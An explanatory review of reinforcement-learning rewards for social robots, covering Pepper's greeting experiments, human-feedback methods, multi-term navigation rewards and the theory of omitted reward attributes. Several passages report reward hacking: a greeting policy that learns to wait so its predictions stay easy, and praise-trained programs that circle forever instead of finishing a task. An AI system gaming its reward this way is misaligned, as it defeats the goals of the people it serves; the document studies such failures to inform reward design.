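In public, the trained network got a handshake in only 48% of its attempts. One reason was that it had no memory beyond its eight input frames, which covered less than a second at ten frames per second. It couldn't distinguish a visitor who had just shaken hands and was still standing there from one who was about to, so Pepper offered its hand again. After a few seconds of this, people stopped responding.

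This network could not have learned the difference from any reward, because its input lacked the necessary information. A timer and one rule, such as "after a handshake, do not offer another for a minute", would have been enough.

Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017), in *Show, Attend and Interact*, increased the share of handshake offers that succeeded without improving the robot's choice of actions. They added an attention mechanism that divides each image into 49 regions and weights each one, so that the network relies mainly on the regions with the largest weights. Before acting, Pepper turned its body and head towards the part of the scene that had received the most attention. The volunteers accepted 90.5% of this network's choices, almost exactly the same share as before, but in public 74% of its handshake offers succeeded, compared with 48% for the earlier network.

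The researchers think this happened because people are more willing to interact with a robot that shows where its attention is. If they are right, the volunteers could not have noticed the improvement, because they saw only what Pepper's camera had recorded and not Pepper itself. A policy's score on recorded scenes can therefore miss something that makes a large difference to the people in front of the robot. The new version still offered its hand repeatedly to the same person, and the researchers again proposed adding memory.

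### A reward for correct predictions

When only a handshake earns a positive reward, most steps earn nothing. In 2018 Qureshi and colleagues replaced the handshake reward with an intrinsic reward, which the robot's own program generates without waiting for the task to succeed. They trained a second network to estimate, from eight greyscale images and the chosen action, how likely each of three events was at the next step: a handshake, eye contact and a smile. The touch sensor then registered any handshake, and existing image-analysis software detected eye contact and smiles.

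The robot received a reward of 1 if all three predictions were right, −0.1 if all three were wrong, and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore learned to prefer actions whose effects the prediction network could predict. Some other intrinsic reward schemes reward surprising outcomes instead, which encourages a robot to explore but might teach a greeting robot to startle people.

The researchers assumed that human behaviour is predictable and noted that people also prefer actions whose effects they can anticipate. They regarded handshakes, eye contact and smiles as signs of a good encounter, but the reward depends only on how many predictions are correct. The robot receives the same reward whether the network correctly predicts that all three events will happen or that none will.

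Both networks learned from the 13,938 steps of Pepper's first experiment, with no new training data. The researchers then tried three policies in a public place, one per day, for 600 steps over about two hours around lunchtime. Volunteers also judged the policies' choices in 560 recorded scenes, using the same procedure as before.

| Policy | Agreement with the judges (F1) | Share of handshake offers that succeeded |
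|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.238 | 0.170 |
| Trained with the handshake reward | 0.949 | 0.481 |
| Trained with the prediction reward | 0.968 | 0.514 |

The F1 score combines two proportions. For handshakes, these are the share of the robot's offers that the judges thought right and the share of scenes calling for a handshake in which the robot offered one. F1 is 1 if both are perfect and low if either is low.

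The best-supported result of these experiments is that both trained policies did far better than random actions, in the recorded scenes and in public. This shows that a network can learn to choose among four greetings in a way that people mostly accept, using touch-sensor readings and camera images but no labelled examples of good greetings.

The evidence that the prediction reward is better than the handshake reward is much weaker. In 560 recorded scenes, the policy trained with the handshake reward made about 29 mistakes and the one trained with the prediction reward made 18, a difference of 11. But the results of the first experiment imply that the handshake policy made 52 mistakes in the same number of scenes. The handshake policy's two results therefore differ by 23 mistakes, about twice the difference between the two rewards. The images, the judges' standards or details of the training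 may have changed between the two tests.

The overall scores also don't show a trade-off between the two policies. The prediction-trained policy waved 96% of the time when the judges wanted a wave, compared with 69% for the handshake-trained policy. But it did something else in 14% of the scenes where the judges wanted Pepper to wait, while the handshake-trained policy always waited. Which policy is better depends on whether a missed greeting is worse than an unwanted one.

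The public trial cannot settle the matter, because each policy had only one day. A different crowd could have changed the result, and regular visitors may have grown used to the robot by the third day, when the handshake-trained policy ran. The gap between 0.481 and 0.514 is small. If each policy made 150 independent offers, a quarter of its 600 steps, two equally good policies would differ by at least this much more than half the time. The gap between either of these policies and the random policy would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

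The points the policies earned in public are harder to explain. The prediction-trained policy earned 66 in 600 steps and the random policy earned 17. Qureshi and colleagues take this as evidence that the trained policy made people's reactions more predictable. However, the 560 test scenes also came from random behaviour, and the prediction network got all three events right in 88.9% of them. At that rate, random actions should have earned more than 500 points. The researchers attribute the low totals to people losing interest in a repetitive robot, but people who ignore a robot should be easy to predict. Either the predictions were much worse in public, or the program did not award points exactly as the published rule describes.

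### How the penalty changed Pepper's manners

In the first experiment, Qureshi and colleagues also trained five networks that differed only in the penalty for a refused handshake, which was 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. The robot tried to shake hands all the time with no penalty but was reluctant to try at all with a penalty of 1, which the researchers describe as a change from amiable to rude. The volunteers judged the network trained with a penalty of 0.1 most favourably.

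The acceptance rate needed to break even explains most of this. Leaving later rewards aside, people must accept a share p / (1 + p) of handshake offers when the penalty is p, which is 0%, 9%, 17%, 33% and 50% for the five penalties. In the later public trial, people accepted 17% of the offers that Pepper made at random. Random offers would thus gain points with a penalty of 0.1, roughly break even at 0.2, and lose points at 0.5 or 1. A trained network can pick better moments, but fewer moments are good enough as the penalty rises.

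The prediction reward had a similar weakness. When the researchers raised the penalty for getting all three events wrong, the robot mostly waited, occasionally looked at someone, and avoided waving and handshakes. Waving and handshakes can change what people are doing, which makes the next moment harder to predict than if the robot just waits. The researchers write that the network "hacked" the reward by avoiding difficult predictions instead of learning to make better ones. The volunteers again preferred the behaviour that came from a penalty of 0.1.

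The researchers also varied the reward for partly correct predictions. A "strict" version gave −0.1 unless all three predictions were right, and a "kind" version gave 0.8 for one correct prediction and 0.9 for two. The volunteers' judgements favoured the "neutral" version, which gave 0 for one or two correct predictions. The researchers could not have determined the best reward from the robot's own experience, because each reward defines success differently, so they used people's opinions as a standard from outside the learning process.

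### Recognising behaviour that nobody can define

Qureshi and colleagues say they did not reward socially acceptable behaviour directly because human actions are too diverse for anyone to quantify what is socially acceptable. Yet they did quantify it in their evaluation. Volunteers judged the robot's choices scene by scene, and the researchers turned those judgements into a score that they used to compare rewards.

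These positions are compatible. Nobody had a formula for calculating from camera images whether an action was acceptable, but the volunteers could judge a single scene without one, just as people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. McDowell's account of kindness leads us to expect this, because he thinks people can see what a situation calls for even though they cannot reduce that ability to rules.

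Designers who can't write down what makes a greeting acceptable can therefore still measure how often a robot's greetings are acceptable, provided they have recordings and willing judges, and use the results to change the robot. In these experiments, people's judgements influenced the robot only through the researchers' choice of reward. The volunteers gave their verdicts after training, and the researchers never used those verdicts as rewards for the robot's actions.

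The researchers used the same test scenes to compare the penalties and to measure the winning network's reported score. When several networks are compared, part of the winner's lead is usually luck, so this score is probably somewhat too high. Testing the winner on a fresh set of scenes would have corrected for this.

The volunteers also based each judgment on less than a second of video. That is long enough to show that a person is facing the robot with free hands, but not that the same person has already shaken hands with it twice. Someone who had watched the whole encounter might have rejected a handshake that the volunteers approved.

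### Later robots and attempts to repeat the result

Later projects applied deep reinforcement learning to other social skills. Akalin and Loutfi describe a robotic head that learned where to look by combining sound and vision. It earned reward for keeping people in view, and more if they were speaking, and it did better than hand-written strategies. They also describe Nico, a robot that learned to show emotions with lights around its eyebrows and mouth. People did supply Nico's reward, by deciding whether an expression suited the conversation.

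*Learning Socially Appropriate Robot Approaching Behavior Toward Groups using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) moved the training into simulation. A simulated Pepper learned to approach small groups of people, with a reward based on simulated social norms, before the researchers tried the behaviour on a real robot. Training in simulation removes the need for weeks of awkward encounters, but the designers have to model the norms first. In their shopping-mall experiment, Song and colleagues trained a robot among real visitors, but they used a bandit rather than a deep network.

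The closest attempt to repeat the greeting experiment was also in simulation. Belo (2023), in *Aprendizado por reforço profundo para robótica social usando sinais sociais*, rewrote Pepper's network in Python because the original software had become obsolete, and trained it on simulated people. Training lasted 14 episodes of about 2,000 interactions each, twice as many as with the real Pepper. The network learned, but its results were still unstable at the end, which Belo attributes to the small number of episodes.

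After 15,000 training episodes, the simulated robot waved far too often, even when nobody was there. The original reward did not penalise waving, which sometimes attracted a person from a distance. The simulated people reacted according to probability tables, so the robot might have learned something different from real passers-by. To address the instability, Belo, Azevedo and colleagues (2022) introduced a new network in *Deep Q-network for social robotics using emotional social signals*. It trains for thousands of episodes and also takes people's facial emotions as input.

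Nobody appears to have repeated the 14 days of training with real people on a larger scale. Qureshi and colleagues released their code and depth images but kept the greyscale images private to protect the people in them. Other researchers can therefore retrain only the depth stream, whose choices the volunteers accepted in about two-thirds of the scenes.

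## Where can the reward come from when success has no definition?

The volunteers who judged Pepper's greetings could recognise an acceptable one, although nobody could define it. Designers can turn judgements like these into reward, as well as other signs of how people respond, such as a finished task, a push on the robot's arm or a smile.

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) screened 199 publications from 2020 to 2025 and analysed the 20 that trained robots with feedback from real people and measured its effects on both. No kind of feedback suited every task. Human feedback alone was not enough to train a good policy, so researchers often began in simulation, sometimes with artificial feedback, and brought people in later. Half of the studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and the participants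 in the larger studies did not represent the robots' intended users.

### Task outcomes

When a robot's job has a visible result, a program can calculate the reward from that result without anyone giving feedback, as with Pepper's handshake sensor. Akalin and Loutfi describe Furhat, a robot head that used speech or gaze to help people find matching cards in a memory game. If its hint led the player to the right pair, it earned a fixed reward minus an amount the designers had set for that kind of hint. A hint with no effect earned a negative reward. Casper, a robot that helps people with dementia make tea, earned reward when the person stayed focused and completed the right step.

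Rewarding a robot for the outcome of a task takes no effort from the user, but it only works when the designers can define success. In a card-matching game, a matched pair doesn't show whether the player wanted help. The designers of a group of robots that served drinks averaged two scores, one for bringing the drink the customer preferred and one for the customer's satisfaction, but they still needed a way to measure satisfaction.

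### Ratings

The most direct way to find out what people think of an action is to ask them. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had people watch a simulated robot and press one key for +1 and another for −1. Repeated presses made the signal stronger. Because people need time to react, the program assigned each press to what the robot was doing 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier.

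The robot learned a reward model from the trainer's button presses. The model predicts how people would rate a behaviour, and this prediction serves as the reward, so the robot could keep learning when the trainer gave no feedback. But the trainer still had to watch closely, which is hard for someone who has other things to do.

Coroiu and colleagues tested whether the person or the system should decide when to give a rating. In a virtual workshop, 44 people sorted crates that a humanoid robot brought them, and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether the robot kept enough distance from others. For 21 of them, the question appeared after every third crate the robot carried to the conveyor belt, while the other 23 opened it whenever they liked.

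People who received prompts gave more ratings (9.2 on average, compared with 5.2) and did not report more mental effort. However, 93% of their ratings were positive, compared with 78% in the other group. Unprompted ratings also agreed much better with how safe people later said they had felt. The prompts came just after a completed delivery, so they could easily miss an earlier moment of alarm. The wording may also have mattered, because the robot always stopped before a collision, so its distance was in that sense always sufficient.

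No robot learned from these ratings, so the experiment supports a claim about which ratings contain more information but leaves open how much better a robot trained on them would behave. The researchers excluded four other participants who never gave a rating. A robot that relies on voluntary ratings will meet many such people, and their silence could mean approval, indifference or annoyance.

### Corrections

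A person corrects a robot by showing it what it should have done, for example by suggesting another action or moving its arm. Moreira, Rivas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment*, trained a simulated robot arm to sort objects by colour and shape. The robot took 900 random actions, an adviser chose its next 100, and then the robot continued alone. Robots with an adviser, either a person or a previously trained program, completed the task earlier and made fewer mistakes than a robot that learned without help.

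In this method, the correction replaces the robot's action instead of being converted into a number, and the robot still learns from the ordinary task reward. Moreira and colleagues preferred advice to ratings because earlier research had found that people give more accurate feedback, and keep giving it for longer, when they can suggest actions. The same literature includes a warning that inconsistent advice can be worse for a robot than no advice.

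Even a consistent correction can be ambiguous. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of someone who drags a robot arm away from a laptop. The same movement takes the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the robot could learn a reward for any of these. A visitor who pushes a greeting robot backwards might likewise be objecting to its distance, its speed or its blocking the door.

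Ngui and colleagues keep the robot's movement fixed and let the person move the objects instead of correcting the arm. If the person slides the laptop aside and leaves everything else alone, only the laptop can explain the change. In a test with a harmless cup beside the laptop, none of the four models learned from corrections to the arm that the laptop, not the cup, mattered. With edits to the scene, one model came close to the correct answer. The researchers produced all the corrections and edits themselves, so nobody yet knows whether ordinary users' edits would be as clean.

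### Comparisons and reward models

People who can't say how good a greeting was on a scale from 1 to 5 may still find it easy to say which of two greetings was better. A designer can collect many such choices and train a reward model on them. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each behaviour a score r and turns the scores into the probability that a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B:

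P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Suppose a robot scores 1 for stopping a metre away from a visitor and 0 for stopping at 30 centimetres. The probability that someone prefers the larger distance is then 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73%. It would be 88% if the scores differed by 2, and 50% if they were equal. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11 and 10 also give 73%.

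Training runs this calculation backwards, from recorded choices to scores. A neural network takes in a description or recording of each behaviour and outputs a score, and training adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, and a person picks A, training changes the scores only a little, because they already gave that choice a probability of 73%. If the person picks B, training pushes the scores 2.7 times as strongly in the opposite direction. If 73 of 100 people prefer A, the difference between their scores settles at about 1.

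Other kinds of feedback can also be treated as preferences. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a correction as a preference for the corrected movement over the original one. They treat an emergency stop as a preference for staying still over carrying on, and a demonstration as a preference for one course of action over all the alternatives. This allows a single reward model to learn from all these kinds of feedback.

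Larian and colleagues also calculated how far each kind of feedback narrows down the possible rewards, assuming that people choose consistently. When each kind was limited to five examples in a small simulated task, demonstrations ruled out the most rewards, because a person who gives one is choosing it over many alternatives at once. With unlimited examples, comparisons ruled out the most, because people can compare behaviours that nobody would ever demonstrate. Emergency stops ruled out the least in both cases. Comparisons are easy for the person to give, but the designer therefore needs many of them and has to choose pairs worth comparing.

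### Teaching Pepper to gesture

Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) used both ratings and comparisons in *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 wrote code that moved Pepper's joints while the robot spoke 50 everyday phrases, such as greetings, apologies and encouragement. In each of five rounds, 50 new participants watched videos of the gestures and rated each one from 1 to 5 for how expressive, relevant and fluid it was. Each gesture received 20 ratings.

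After every round but the last, the researchers averaged the ratings and used them to pair better gestures with worse ones. They then fine-tuned the language model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred outputs more likely without training a separate reward model. They also summarised the participants' written comments and added the summaries to the model's prompt.

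The gestures in the fifth round scored significantly higher than those in the first on all three scales and for all five kinds of phrase, but the improvements were moderate. The average relevance score for encouragement gestures rose from 2.00 to 2.78, while the largest gain in expressiveness was 0.32 points. About half of the final ratings were above 3. Most of the gain came from the comments in the prompt, and fine-tuning mainly made the movements more relevant and fluid.

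The robot's gestures also became less varied. After people complained about its arm movements, the model almost stopped moving the arms, and in the next round it often just nodded. When the researchers removed the comments from the final model's prompt, it used the same four or five gestures for everything. Each participant had rated gestures one at a time, so the data contained no penalty for using the same nod for an apology and a greeting. Someone who talked to Pepper every day would notice the repetition much sooner than someone who rated 20 short videos.

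### Smiles, heartbeats and brain signals

Unlike ratings, corrections and comparisons, implicit signals don't interrupt what people are doing, because people produce them anyway. Akalin and Loutfi describe a robot that read sentences to people and converted their facial expressions into rewards of −1 for dislike, 0 for a neutral face and 1 for liking. Another robot, Brian 2.0, encouraged people during a memory game while a sensor clipped to the ear measured their heart rate. Its actions counted as successful if the player went from stressed to calm.

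These signals take no effort from the user but are hard to interpret. A player's heart rate may fall because the robot said something kind or because the game got easier. Akalin and Loutfi add that social signals change gradually, which slows learning.

Brain activity might offer a faster signal. When people see something go wrong, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, the error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a neural network to take two seconds of these recordings and estimate the probability p that the person had seen an error. The reward was 1 − p, so an estimate of 80% gave a reward of 0.2. Kim added this to a reward for completing the task and a penalty for collisions.

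A simulated robot arm trained with the combined reward learned to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting other objects. In the last third of training, it succeeded in 39% of test runs. An arm that received only the task reward and the collision penalty never succeeded, and an arm that received both plus a hand-designed reward for staying near the ideal path succeeded in 54%. Kim calls the brain-signal and hand-designed results comparable, although the brain-signal arm succeeded over a quarter less often. Results also varied widely from run to run.

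The recordings came from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment. None of them saw the simulated arm, so their judgement cannot have determined which recording was paired with which of its moves. The experiment therefore tests whether a robot can learn from a noisy error signal, not whether people's brains would produce the right signal in response to this arm, let alone to a robot that stands slightly too close.

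For most people, the network classified between 70% and 90% of the recordings correctly. If one move in ten is a mistake and the network classifies 80% of both mistakes and good moves correctly, then in 100 moves it flags 8 of the 10 mistakes but also 18 of the 90 good moves. Most of the moves it flags are therefore good. A robot can still learn from this, because good moves earn more on average, but it needs many repetitions. Kim's arm trained for 150,000 steps. Café customers won't supply that many reactions or wear a 32-electrode cap while they eat.

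### Praise, fatigue and rising standards

Reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed standard, but people don't give feedback that way. Knox and Stone examined 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these, 45 gave more praise than punishment, and one gave equal amounts of each. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs could not clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than punishment.

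People also respond less as training goes on. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared four training setups and found that in each, trainers pressed keys more and more often at the start, then much less often. This decline was one reason for trying to learn from their faces instead. Akalin and Loutfi attribute such declines to boredom and fatigue, and note that the robot's total reward falls as a result.

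A decline in praise can also be a sensible way to teach. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) presents evidence that people judge an action against what the learner currently does. A trainer may praise a clumsy approach because it is better than the last one, and punish the same approach a week later. A trainer may also stop praising a good action once the robot does it reliably. If the program treats each rating as a measurement of the action itself, it will wrongly lower its estimate of a good action. It can avoid this mistake by treating praise as a sign of improvement on the robot's current behaviour.

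Trainers can only adjust their standards sensibly if they know what the robot has learned, and often they don't. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on people who teach robots. In some of the experiments, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and other reactions convinced people that it was learning. They exaggerated their movements and changed their timing to help it.

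Several remedies limit these problems without removing them. Moreira and colleagues describe giving the trainer a budget, a fixed number of interventions to use early in training or when the robot makes a mistake. Dallas and colleagues found that the timing of feedback seemed to affect learning more than its amount, although they drew their 20 papers from a single reference list. A robot can also signal when it is ready. Akalin and Loutfi report that people who taught a robot named Leonardo waited for it to make eye contact before continuing. The signal has to reflect what the program is doing, or it will mislead people as the scripted robots did.

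### The robot that never finishes

Generous praise can stop a robot from completing its task. Suppose a robot guides visitors to a lift, and they praise it with 0.1 at every step. On arrival it earns a final reward of 1 and the encounter ends. If the robot can instead lead people in circles and still collect 0.1 per step, the return from circling for ever is

0.1 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + … = 0.1 / (1 − γ)

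With a discount factor γ of 0.95, circling is worth 2, twice the reward for finishing. A robot that maximises its return will stand next to the lift and turn back. With γ at 0.8, circling is worth only 0.5, so the robot finishes. Circling and finishing are worth the same when γ is 0.9.

Knox and Stone call this the problem of positive circuits. To test it, they used reward models based on 19 of the people who had trained the simulated car to train new programs with different discount factors (γ). With γ at 1, all 19 programs had the worst possible performance, and with γ at 0.99, 18 did. The programs collected more predicted praise as they got worse at reaching the top of the hill. Knox and Stone watched five of the failed programs, and each was going round in a loop.

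Those trainers had worked with a program that considered only immediate reward, so they might have praised a more far-sighted one differently. So in another experiment, 42 people trained a simulated robot to navigate a small maze, each with one of five discount factors. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. Knox and Stone examined the resulting reward models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and found that 35 of the 42 contained at least one loop that earned more praise than punishment. Some trainers noticed that praise wasn't working and switched to punishment, but half of those who mostly punished still created such a loop.

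Lowering the discount factor is the simplest remedy, and researchers had been doing this for years before Knox and Stone explained why it helped. But it makes the robot short-sighted. If four unpraised steps separate the guide robot from the lift, with γ at 0.8 the final reward is worth 0.8⁴, or 0.41. That is less than the 0.5 from circling, so the robot goes back to circling. With γ at 0 the robot won't circle to earn later praise, but it can't plan either, so people have to judge every step.

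Another remedy is to let the task continue after the robot reaches the goal. In a new version of the maze, the robot returned to the start each time it reached the goal, and the program treated everything as one long session, so finishing no longer cut off future praise. Performance was generally good at every discount factor below 1, and robots with high discount factors learned where the goal was instead of memorising a route.

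This remedy worked less well when the program mainly updated its estimates for situations close to the robot's current one. Knox and Stone list Q-learning among the methods that usually update this way, so the remedy may be weaker in systems that learn from camera images.

Reward models trained on comparisons don't automatically avoid the loop either. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the clips' total rewards, so when people compare clips of equal length, adding 0.1 to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted choices. But that addition can determine whether the guide robot ever reaches the lift. The designer therefore has to fix the zero point another way, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to 0.

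### When people disagree

These methods usually combine many people's feedback into one number. Suppose 100 visitors rate a robot's approach, and 60 give it +1 and 40 give it −1. The mean is (60 − 40) / 100 = 0.2. If waiting earns 0, a robot that maximises this reward will approach everyone, including the 40% who dislike being approached.

The mean would also be 0.2 if 20 people liked the approach and 80 didn't care, and that would be a much better reason to approach everyone. Comparisons have the same weakness. If 60 of 100 people prefer an approach to being left alone, the Bradley–Terry model fits a difference of about 0.4 between the scores. It would fit the same difference if all 100 people had the same slight preference and often changed their minds. Lee and colleagues averaged the ratings for each gesture before forming their pairs, so a bow that some people loved and others found absurd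 would have looked average.

More ratings don't solve this problem, because they only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise. The robot needs to tell the two groups apart. It could then approach the 60 and leave the 40 alone, which would raise the average reward per visitor from 0.2 to 0.6. Akalin and Loutfi count a separate policy for each user among the main advantages of reinforcement learning. They describe a robot called ARIO that learned how each person preferred to be interrupted while reading, which took two hours of interaction. That is feasible in a home or an office, but a robot that greets strangers may have only a few seconds with each of them. It would have to go by visible signs, such as whether someone looks back at it.

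When the robot can't tell people apart, its behaviour depends on the penalty for an unwelcome approach, just as Pepper's depended on the penalty for a refused handshake. If the designer counts an unwelcome approach as −2 instead of −1, the mean reward for the same 100 visitors becomes (60 − 80) / 100 = −0.2, and the robot approaches nobody.

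## What happens when the reward captures only part of good behaviour?

Even if everyone agreed on how an encounter went, designers would still have to choose which aspect of it to score. A visitor who asks Sota for directions may enjoy the conversation, keep it going or end it politely, and none of these guarantees the others. Song and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by running the same robot in the same shopping mall with three different rewards.

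Under the rating reward, an encounter succeeded if the visitor gave it 6 or 7 out of 7 on a tablet afterwards. The researchers did not count a 5 as a success, because visitors rated so generously that most encounters would have passed. The goodbye reward required the conversation to end with thanks or a farewell, and the two-turn reward required the visitor to speak at least twice. Three of the researchers watched each encounter through a camera and decided by majority vote whether it met these last two criteria.

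None of the rewards recorded whether the visitor found the shop. A visitor who understood the directions at once and walked off in silence counted as a failure under both the goodbye and the two-turn reward, but one who had to ask again because the answer made no sense counted as a success under the two-turn reward.

### Six speaking styles and three rewards

Sota chose its speaking style by Thompson sampling, so the experiment tested a bandit algorithm rather than deep reinforcement learning. Before learning began, the researchers planned five trials of each style under each reward. Under the goodbye reward, concise speech at normal speed succeeded in four of its five trials and fast, detailed speech in none. If every style's success and failure counts start at 1, the mean estimated success rate after these trials was 0.71 for the normal, concise style and 0.14 for the fast, detailed one.

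From then on, Sota drew a random number from each style's curve and used the style with the highest number. The number for fast, detailed speech had a 0.6⁶, or about 5%, chance of being above 0.4, and it still had to be higher than the numbers for the five other styles. Three more failures cut the chance to 0.6⁹, or 1%.

The table shows how often each style succeeded, including the trials before learning began.

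| Speaking style | Rating reward | Goodbye reward | Two-turn reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 18 of 44 (41%) | 32 of 96 (33%) | 118 of 198 (60%) |
| Slow, detailed | 19 of 39 (49%) | 0 of 9 | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Normal, concise | 62 of 98 (63%) | 58 of 148 (39%) | 55 of 99 (56%) |
| Normal, detailed | 146 of 240 (61%) | 38 of 105 (36%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Fast, concise | 6 of 16 (38%) | 44 of 114 (39%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
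| Fast, detailed | 24 of 43 (56%) | 0 of 8 | 70 of 117 (60%) |

With the rating reward, Sota spoke at normal speed in 70% of encounters. With the goodbye reward, it divided its time among four styles and almost never used the other two. With the two-turn reward, it most often chose slow, concise speech, in 42% of encounters. Its second most frequent choice was fast, detailed speech, which never succeeded under the goodbye reward. Song and colleagues conclude that the best way for the robot to speak depends on the goal.

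They suggest that detailed answers prolong a conversation and so prevent a clean ending. That can't be the whole explanation, because conversations with detailed speech at normal speed ended in a goodbye 36% of the time, about as often as those with the concise styles. Chance may explain part of the 0 out of 8 result. A style that succeeds 30% of the time will fail in all eight of eight attempts about 6% of the time. Five of the eight failures also came before learning began. A bandit that stops choosing a style after early failures collects little of the data needed to correct an estimate that is too low.

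The researchers also ran 450 encounters in which Sota used all the styles about equally often, apparently scoring each encounter in all three ways. Of the 74 encounters with fast, detailed speech, 35 ended in a goodbye. The two fast styles ranked first and second on all three measures. Normal, concise speech, which had been the most successful style under the goodbye reward, came last for goodbyes, at 24%.

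These 450 encounters took place mainly on holidays and the others mostly on weekdays, so Song and colleagues did not consider the comparison fair. Their main result has a milder version of the same problem. They ran two rewards at a time, on different floors, and started another when one was complete, so the visitors differed from one reward to the next. This may explain some of the differences between the columns of the table.

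Learning also brought no visible gain over using the styles equally. The success rates with and without learning were 57% and 58% for ratings, 36% and 37% for goodbyes, and 57% and 58% for two turns. Holiday visitors may have been easier to please, but the experiment gives no evidence that Sota's learning helped anyone.

The equal-use trial supports a narrower version of the researchers' conclusion, because the crowd was the same for every measure. Normal, concise speech came third of six for high ratings and last for goodbyes. A designer choosing between the slower styles would therefore pick a different one depending on the measure.

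### Speed, distance and comfort in a crowd

Sota received one reward at a time, but a robot that moves through a crowd usually has several goals, and its designers add up the rewards and penalties for them into a single number. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* finds three terms in every study it covers: a reward for arriving, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for coming uncomfortably close to someone.

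Many designers add more terms to the reward, and the survey lists their side effects. A penalty for taking too long makes a robot efficient but suits dense crowds poorly, because safety and manners matter more there than time. Forbidden zones around people improve safety but lead to inefficient routes if they are too large. A reward for smooth turns makes movement look natural but can limit the robot to one style of movement.

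Keeping away from people is not always good either. In *Learning Socially Appropriate Robot Approaching Behavior Toward Groups using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the simulated Pepper had to join a conversation, so a reward for distance would have worked against the task. Its reward came from simulated forces. One pushed the robot out of people's personal space, another pulled it towards the group if it stayed too far out, and a third favoured a position about as far from the group's centre as everyone else's.

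*Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) compared four rewards for a simulated robot among 15 simulated pedestrians. All four gave 10 points for reaching the goal, deducted 10 for a collision, and rewarded progress towards the goal. One had no social term, one penalised closeness to people, one penalised approaching people at high relative speed, and the researchers' own used a model of personal space.

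Their model surrounds each person with a field of discomfort that fades with distance d. It adds four bell-shaped curves, one for each zone in the anthropologist Edward Hall's theory of interpersonal distance:

φ(d) = Σ Aₖ exp[−(d − μₖ)² / 2σₖ²]

The curves peak at distances μₖ of 0, 0.45, 1 and 2.6 metres, and their weights Aₖ fall from 0.5 for the closest to 0.05 for the farthest. With the published widths σₖ, the discomfort is about 0.62 where the person stands, 0.42 at 0.45 metres, 0.22 at 1 metre and 0.05 at 2.6 metres. The program combines everyone's fields into a map and averages it around the robot, with nearby locations counting most. The robot loses points when this average rises and gains points when it falls.

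The results below are for one of the two networks that the researchers trained, in a simulated corridor.

| Social term in the reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Time within 45 cm of someone | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 27% | 10.9% | 0.16 m |
| Distance | 67% | 31% | 7.9% | 0.34 m |
| Relative speed | 59% | 37% | 6.6% | 0.35 m |
| Personal space | 74% | 23% | 5.5% | 0.67 m |

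The penalty for relative speed can improve one part of good behaviour at the expense of another. With one network, the robot spent much less time close to people but collided with them more often. With the other network, the same penalty raised the share of runs that reached the goal from 60% to 77%. The effect of a reward therefore depends on both what it measures and the network that learns from it.

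The personal-space reward did best overall, though it made the robot's route about 6% longer in the corridor. Part of its lead was to be expected, because the comfort measures are close to what this reward encourages. No person rated the robot's behaviour. Soualhi and colleagues also calculated comfort only from runs that reached the goal, which leaves out the encounters that ended worst. Even with the best reward, collisions occurred in 10% to 23% of runs, depending on the network and the scenario, which is too often for use in a shopping mall.

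The personal-space reward also does little to penalise temporary intrusions. It depends on changes in discomfort, so the robot gets most of the penalty back when it moves away. Suppose the robot cuts between two friends and raises the average discomfort by 0.1. The researchers multiply changes by 15, so the robot loses 1.5 points. If it leaves ten steps later, it gains 1.5 points, which are worth 1.5 × 0.99¹⁰ = 1.36 at the discount factor of 0.99. The net penalty is only 0.14 points, so a robot that maximised this reward perfectly would gain little by going around the friends. The trained robots did keep their distance, presumably because an immediate penalty affects learning even if a later gain almost cancels it.

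Making the reward more detailed did not help. Soualhi and colleagues tried a version in which personal space depended on the direction a person was walking, as it often does in hand-built planners. The share of time the robot spent within 45 centimetres of people rose from 6.6% to 11.7% with one network and from 9.2% to 13.8% with the other. They think the penalties changed too abruptly as people turned, which made learning harder. When the social term was weighted too heavily, the robot avoided gaps it could have used and reached its goal less often.

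### Why an omission can matter so much

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show why a small gap in a reward can cause large damage. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people value. More of each is better, but resources are limited, so eventually the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The reward counts only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the reward.

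Their first theorem states that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If the robot settled while an omitted attribute was still above its minimum, it could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that the reward counts. This would raise the reward, so the robot had not yet reached the maximum.

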